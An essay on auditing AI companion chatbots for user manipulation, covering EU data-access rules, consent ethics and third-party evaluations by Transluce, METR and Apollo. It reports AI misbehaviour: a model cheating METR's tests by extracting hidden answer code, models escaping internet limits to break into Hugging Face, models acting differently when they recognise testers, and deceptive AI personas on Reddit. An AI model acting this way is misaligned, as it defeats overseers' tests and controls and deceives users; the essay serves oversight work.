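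It is only partly settled whether researchers' data access under the DSA covers chatbots. The DSA now covers ChatGPT as a search engine, but Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that ChatGPT doesn't search the web in many conversations. They argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission disagrees, researchers might get data on how ChatGPT picks its sources but not on how it comforts people. OpenAI's duties begin in January 2027, so nobody has tested the question yet.

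Requests to other companies have moved slowly. The route opened on 29 October 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, and were still assessing them (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). AlgorithmWatch submitted one of the first applications, to find out whether Google's AI summaries keep people from visiting websites. By September, Vermeulen and Lemoine described AlgorithmWatch as already using the route for that investigation.

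A hired auditor probably can't get data as a vetted researcher under Article 40 of the DSA. Vetted researchers must belong to a research institution, publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025), and show that they are independent of commercial interests. The auditors whom large platforms must appoint under the DSA have their own right to relevant data. The best arrangement for ChatGPT may be for its auditor to use that right while a university team separately requests data under Article 40, so that each can check the other.

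Auditors can get some evidence without reading anyone's chats. ChatGPT will have to publish a repository of its advertisements. In *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) wants the repository to include the hints that advertisers give about which conversations suit their products. An auditor could then see whether a company had asked for its ads to appear in conversations where people describe their symptoms. OpenAI might object that the law refers to groups of people, while the hints describe conversations.

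The companion app is too small for any of this. But its European users have a right under the GDPR to a copy of their personal data, which they can donate to the auditor even if the company won't cooperate.

American researchers have no general equivalent of Article 40. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would have given vetted researchers access to data from large social media platforms, but Congress passed neither version. States have moved faster on chatbots. JCOTS counted nearly 100 bills in 2026 and 16 states with new laws by the end of July, and it urges Virginia to require more transparency. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services, but these reports don't give auditors the conversations.

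### Privacy against evidence

DelusionEval shows how privacy can conflict with auditing. The team removed names and other identifying details with software, and then eight people checked the passages by hand. This worked for 20 messages but wasn't feasible for the longer histories, so the team didn't release them. Some of the behaviour got worse in those longer histories, so outsiders can't fully check one of the study's most important results.

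Anonymising can also spoil a test. Moore and colleagues' software replaced real names with invented full names, some with professional titles. These look odd in a casual chat and might allow a model to detect that it is being tested. For the companion app, the auditor could replace "Ottilie" with another plausible first name and use the same one throughout.

The user's consent doesn't cover everybody in her chats. Her sister never agreed to let an auditor read about her divorce. A careful auditor would therefore do the following:

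- collect only the months and topics that the audit needs
- keep full histories in the secure room, with a record of who opened which conversation
- leave other people out of the notes, and publish no result based on fewer than, say, ten users
- set a date for deleting everything, and forbid the company to use the donated logs for training or marketing
- let donors withdraw their logs until the analysis begins.

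Users in the secure room's random sample may not have consented to being studied. Asking permission first would bring back the skew in donated logs, so the auditor has to trade some representativeness for consent, or the reverse. For most questions, it seems reasonable to let software run counts on everyone's conversations, supervised by a data protection specialist, and to have people read only the conversations of users who consented. The auditor can then compare the counts for those users with the counts for everyone else to see how unusual the volunteers are.

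### Two experiments without consent

An auditor who measures whether manipulation works may have to manipulate people. Two well-known experiments went wrong in doing this, although neither was an audit.

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether moods spread between friends. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at Facebook, and two Cornell University researchers published the results in 2014. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves, but the drop was only about a tenth of a percentage point. Many users were still furious to learn that Facebook had tried to alter their mood.

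The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Nobody told the users about the experiment or let them opt out, and the journal later published an expression of concern about this. Cornell's ethics board didn't review the experiment, because Facebook had run it and the Cornell researchers had only worked with the results. Anyone who could read Facebook in English was eligible, so the participants could have included teenagers.

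The same gap can arise in an audit. Reading the results of A/B tests that the companion app's company has already run doesn't expose anyone to further manipulation. But if the auditor asks for a new test, the auditor is responsible for what happens to the users, even if the company runs it.

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments without disclosing that an AI had written them, which broke the forum's rules. Some posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers' instructions to the model falsely stated that the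 users had consented.

The researchers argued that telling people would have ruined the test, and that they had read each comment to make sure it was harmless. The first argument has some force, since people behave differently when they know they are talking to a machine. The forum's members had also invited others to change their minds, but they had asked for arguments, not an invented account of rape. The forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using the forum's old posts, without experimenting on its members.

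Ethics review alone didn't prevent this. The university's committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and the team decided not to publish. As a result, the draft's potentially important finding, that the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's, never went through proper review.

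### Rules for a sound experiment

The auditor of the companion app should get approval from an outside ethics committee before recruiting anyone, and the contract should make the committee's conditions binding. If the design changes, the committee should review it again. Approval is a minimum requirement, since these committees rely mainly on what the researchers tell them.

Participants must agree to take part, but they needn't know everything beforehand. The auditor can tell them that the study is about how people use chatbots, that different people will get different versions, and that some details will be withheld until the end. They should know that they are talking to an AI and that they can stop at any time without losing their payment. However, people who know they are being watched may log off sooner than usual, and the experiment would then understate the effect.

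If the test involves changing a person's belief, the belief should be one that has no real consequences for them. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements. An auditor could test whether the character can persuade someone to prefer one made-up brand of tea over another, but should never test whether it can persuade someone to stop taking their lithium.

The auditor can use a gentler design to study how the app responds to goodbyes. The app already pressures users to stay, so the auditor can give half of the volunteers a version that simply says goodbye and leave the other half with the app as it is. Nobody is then exposed to more manipulation than they would have been anyway. But if early results show that the existing version is making people lose sleep, the auditor can't keep half of the volunteers on it just to get a clearer result.

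The stopping rules therefore have to be in place before the first participant signs up. Besides the earlier rule about suicidal thoughts, another might require moving a participant to the plain version after three nights of badly broken sleep. An outside monitoring board should apply the rules, because the audit team will want to finish the study.

Afterwards, the auditor should explain to each participant what the character did and why, correct anything false it told them, and let them withdraw their data. It's worth checking a week later whether the correction worked. People who drop out need the same explanation, perhaps more than those who finish, since some will have left because the study upset them.

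Children shouldn't be in the experimental group whose chatbot pressures users to stay when they say goodbye, even with a parent's permission. An auditor can learn a good deal from simulated teenagers and from logs that a teenager and her parents agree to share. The auditor should also screen people in crisis out of experiments and study past conversations instead, although the evidence about them will be weaker.

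Even past conversations can require action. A reader in the secure room may find that someone wrote about killing herself the night before. The auditor and the company should agree beforehand how confidentiality applies in such cases, who will contact the user, how quickly, and which clinician is on call.

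## What early third-party evaluations have shown

Outsiders have evaluated several AI companies, mostly for risks other than manipulation. Their reports and contracts show which terms companies have accepted. A buyer can compare the evaluations by asking who did the work, what they could see, who paid, who controlled the report, and whether the work covered manipulation.

### Transluce's mental health evaluation

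The closest thing so far to an outside audit of the companion app is a test of how chatbots respond to people in crisis. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published it on 31 August 2026. The lab tested 77 model variants from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

In one evaluation, researchers created 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and ran more than 50,000 conversations. If these were spread evenly, each variant would have had about 650 conversations, roughly four with each user. Automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion or helping the user reach another person.

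More than 30 clinical experts, from organisations such as the American Psychological Association and Crisis Text Line, helped to define and validate the 14 behaviours. Half of these have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The rest are less clear-cut, such as helping to write a story when the details suggest that it's about the user's own suicide. This was a sensible use of clinicians, who said what to look for while software counted how often it occurred.

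OpenAI and Anthropic also gave Transluce unusual help. According to Axios' *Study*, they scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the chats themselves. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users more realistic. The simulated users should therefore resemble people who talk to ChatGPT and Claude, but they may write quite differently from someone who has spent six months with an AI boyfriend.

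The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. A buyer can use these percentages, like SIM-VAIL's scores, to compare models but not to estimate how often a model reinforces delusions or mania in ordinary use.

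The improvement over time is less certain. Transluce could access the older models only through the API, because their developers no longer offer them in the consumer apps. The Princeton study described earlier found that GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the ChatGPT website, so app users may have seen a smaller improvement than these figures suggest.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with their APIs. Apart from banners pointing users to sources of help, the models were not generally safer in the apps. So a company that pays to use a model can't assume that a chat product's extra layers will correct the model's behaviour.

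Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping with farewell notes to relatives. Axios reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge someone to seek support and still write the note. The companion app could do something similar by wishing a user good night and adding that it has one more thing to say. An auditor should score the two behaviours separately, as Transluce did, because a single score for the reply would hide one of them.

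These tests only partly covered manipulation. A chatbot that reinforces a delusion may well be exploiting someone's impaired judgement, but the simulated users were all in crisis from the start, so the tests didn't cover a healthy adult who wants to go to bed. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, told Axios that the lab might adapt its approach to harmful manipulation and political persuasion. Even then, tests with simulated users could measure only a model's propensity to manipulate.

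Transluce set a good standard of openness for an auditor of the companion app. It released the transcripts, the judges' scores, the user profiles and the scoring rules, so another team can check its counts or apply stricter rules. It also published a template of its agreements with the three companies and a disclosure of its working conditions under AEF-1.

### When the company approves the report

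METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, worked under much tighter terms when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post before publication. METR says both sides understood this approval as a check for confidential information, and that METR didn't change any conclusions or soften its tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

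OpenAI gave METR API access to the finished model, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. METR focused on what the model could do rather than how it tended to behave, and its report did not cover manipulation of users. METR's main measure was the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's evaluation, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

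| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, but publishing all three let readers see how much depended on one scoring rule. Manipulation auditors should likewise show how their results change with the scoring of doubtful cases, such as a character who says "I'll miss you" and then lets the user leave.

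METR also found the model's bad behaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed it and shared the incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection. The companion app raises a similar problem. If its character stops begging after an audit, it may have stopped manipulating people or learned a subtler method. METR writes that outsiders need deep access to the company's systems to settle this kind of question, and that testing a model just before release isn't enough.

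The approval clause in METR's agreement was not unusual. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. The testers had to get written approval before publishing, and both the contract terms and anything they produced with an unreleased model were confidential.

OpenAI said it reviewed reports to protect confidential information and catch factual errors. Neither purpose requires a right to approve the whole report. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

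METR accepted a narrower form of company control over its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Participating companies shared their most capable internal models and a good deal of non-public information with METR. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public information METR could publish, and METR then wrote the public report.

### Evaluators inside the company

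Tests of a finished model also reveal little about how its behavior developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument about an incident in which OpenAI's models got around limits on internet access during internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose long before outsiders could have tested a final version.

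An embedded assessor works inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to internal systems, documents and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

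The investigators who visited OpenAI couldn't query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. An auditor with six days to check a million conversations for manipulation would face the same problem, and would need time to check the agents' findings by hand.

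In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said the company would not be able to remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. In October Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

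In November, METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up model development. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the report raised concern about how close companies are to using AI to build more powerful models on its own. Outside evaluation can therefore produce findings that are uncomfortable for a company. But the report covered research and development, not how Claude influences the people who talk to it.

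### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Only one group's remit explicitly includes manipulation.

| Assessor | What it examines | Place of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce | OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Named in the remit |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Not named |
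| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | Not named, but METR sets its own priorities within the run |
| Goodfire | The internal activity of models, to monitor and debug training | Not named |

#### Transluce

Transluce staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks from early December, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They will review the scope and quality of OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) in models late in training.

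Transluce's team will see selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It can also question a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read their raw reasoning. This access should let the team find out, for example, whether OpenAI's tests would detect a chatbot that flatters a user until she stops seeing her friends.

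Even if Transluce concludes that OpenAI's manipulation tests are excellent, the models could still fail them. The access it lists also doesn't include users' conversations or A/B test results, so it will have little evidence of how ChatGPT affects people.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can screen them for security problems, confidentiality problems or conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

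Transluce has editorial control over its report. OpenAI sees it in advance and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can say publicly if the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions, and the full version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These terms are clearly better than giving OpenAI approval over the whole report.

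Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction matters less for manipulation than for some other risks, since ordinary users talk only to released models, but it could still hide useful evidence. If an auditor found that an unreleased version of a companion app's character let people leave without fuss, the public would want to know why the company instead released one that tried to keep them from leaving.

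#### Apollo, METR and Goodfire

Apollo Research studies scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it announced that six of its staff would spend four months at OpenAI. They planned to investigate whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI itself uses the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

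Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

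That rule prevents an evaluator from printing office gossip as fact, but it would also slow down an audit of the companion app. If an engineer mentioned over lunch that the plain goodbye had lost an A/B test, the auditor couldn't publish it until the company confirmed it or the test results turned up.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for some outputs over others. It can sample versions of the model saved during the run and search the records for failures that OpenAI missed. With this kind of access, a manipulation auditor could see when a model started to flatter people and what was rewarding the flattery. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

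Goodfire's position is less independent. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings and will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do valuable work, but it is acting more as a consultant than as a third-party auditor.

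By early December 2026, neither Transluce nor Apollo had reported, because Transluce was just starting and Apollo was less than three weeks into its pilot. OpenAI's agreements with METR and Goodfire are equally new. Their published terms are therefore better evidence of what OpenAI would accept than of what embedded assessors can find.

### Too little access, or too much closeness

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its pilot doesn't meet that description. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive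 conversation.

Von Arx's objection matters a good deal for manipulation. Talking with staff helps evaluators find their blind spots, but a list of approved staff drawn up by the safety team might leave out the people who know why a chatbot became clingier, since they may work in product design or marketing.

Apollo has since complained as well. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had also planned to study internal use and detection. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result.

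This dispute became public within three weeks of the announcement, while the pilot was still running. Apollo had insisted on the right to describe the limits of its work. Without that right, a reader of the final report might have assumed that Apollo had examined everything on its original list. The companion app's auditor should have the same right from the first day of the audit, not only when the report comes out.

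OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on OpenAI's list. OpenAI signed its agreements with assessors before any law required it to, and many companies have offered outsiders less.

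Companies have practical reasons for caution too. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone working on site will come across secrets unrelated to the assessment. Findings can create legal and reputational risks, and helping the evaluators takes up employees' time. OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). The request is reasonable if the contract sets a deadline.

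Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms than OpenAI's. The company would give evaluators any information they asked for unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with them. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. A six-week pilot falls well short of this, especially for a product that changes every week.

Other critics worry that embedded evaluators will get too close to the company. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, describes auditors who get a badge and a desk, go to Friday drinks and come to see the staff as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Krywko reports both objections in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*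 Edwards also expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial, whatever the contract says.

It's hard to satisfy both groups of critics, and Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people above all. One compromise for the companion app would be to split the audit between two teams. Embedded staff would gather evidence and interview the engineers, while colleagues who had never visited the office would score the conversations and write the conclusions. Friendships would then have less influence on the verdict, but the audit would cost more and the outside team would depend on what the embedded team chose to collect.

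The models may also react to who is testing them. In August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks but told them they were talking to different kinds of people. The models tended to answer more cautiously when told the person worked at an AI company, though the effects were small on average, according to Krywko. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. Embedded assessors who test the companion app from the company's offices should therefore keep anything that identifies them as staff out of their accounts and messages.

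### Skills these teams had and lacked

Most of these evaluators were looking for models that might escape their developers' control. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 16 assessments for releases by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta since August 2024. They cover strategic deception, scheming, sabotage and similar subjects, and none of the descriptions mentions manipulation of users. Charnock and colleagues recommend three areas as the minimum for embedded assessments to cover, all concerning how AI companies use AI internally. They would extend the approach later, but a company could follow all their advice on scope without anyone checking how its chatbot treats users.

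A model that deceives its developers and a chatbot that keeps people up at night raise some of the same technical problems, including that both may behave better when they recognise a test. Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had previously assessed. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of another model, Claude Opus 4.6, and a manipulation auditor should be equally free to decline.

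The table compares the steps of a manipulation audit with the nearest work by these teams.

| Step | Nearest work so far | What the companion app's auditor would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the criteria | Transluce's 14 behaviours, defined with clinicians | Rules for guilt trips, withheld news and other pressure to stay |
| Find where manipulation could occur | Transluce's comparison of apps and APIs | Notifications, sign-up screens and subscription offers |
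| Measure propensity | Transluce's 50,000 conversations | Healthy users, long histories and a sample of real chats |
| Measure efficacy | None | Experiments with people |
| Look for lasting effects | None | Months of follow-up |
| Judge severity | The clinicians' work on which behaviours matter in a crisis | Judgements about milder harm, such as lost sleep |
| Write the conclusion | Transluce's open data, and Apollo's right to explain its limits | Findings tied to a legal definition |

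These teams were strong in machine learning and test design, and Transluce added clinical knowledge. None of them measured how a model affects people, which requires expertise in experimental psychology. Akbulut and colleagues had that expertise, but they were testing their own company's model. The contractors the EU's AI Office has hired could eventually bring the same expertise to outside evaluations.

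Chiodo argues that an audit team should have a counterpart for every role on the development team, because without one, nobody can audit that role's work. At the companion app's company, different people write the character's lines, design the notifications and run the A/B tests. An audit team of machine learning engineers and psychiatrists would have no counterpart for any of these three roles.
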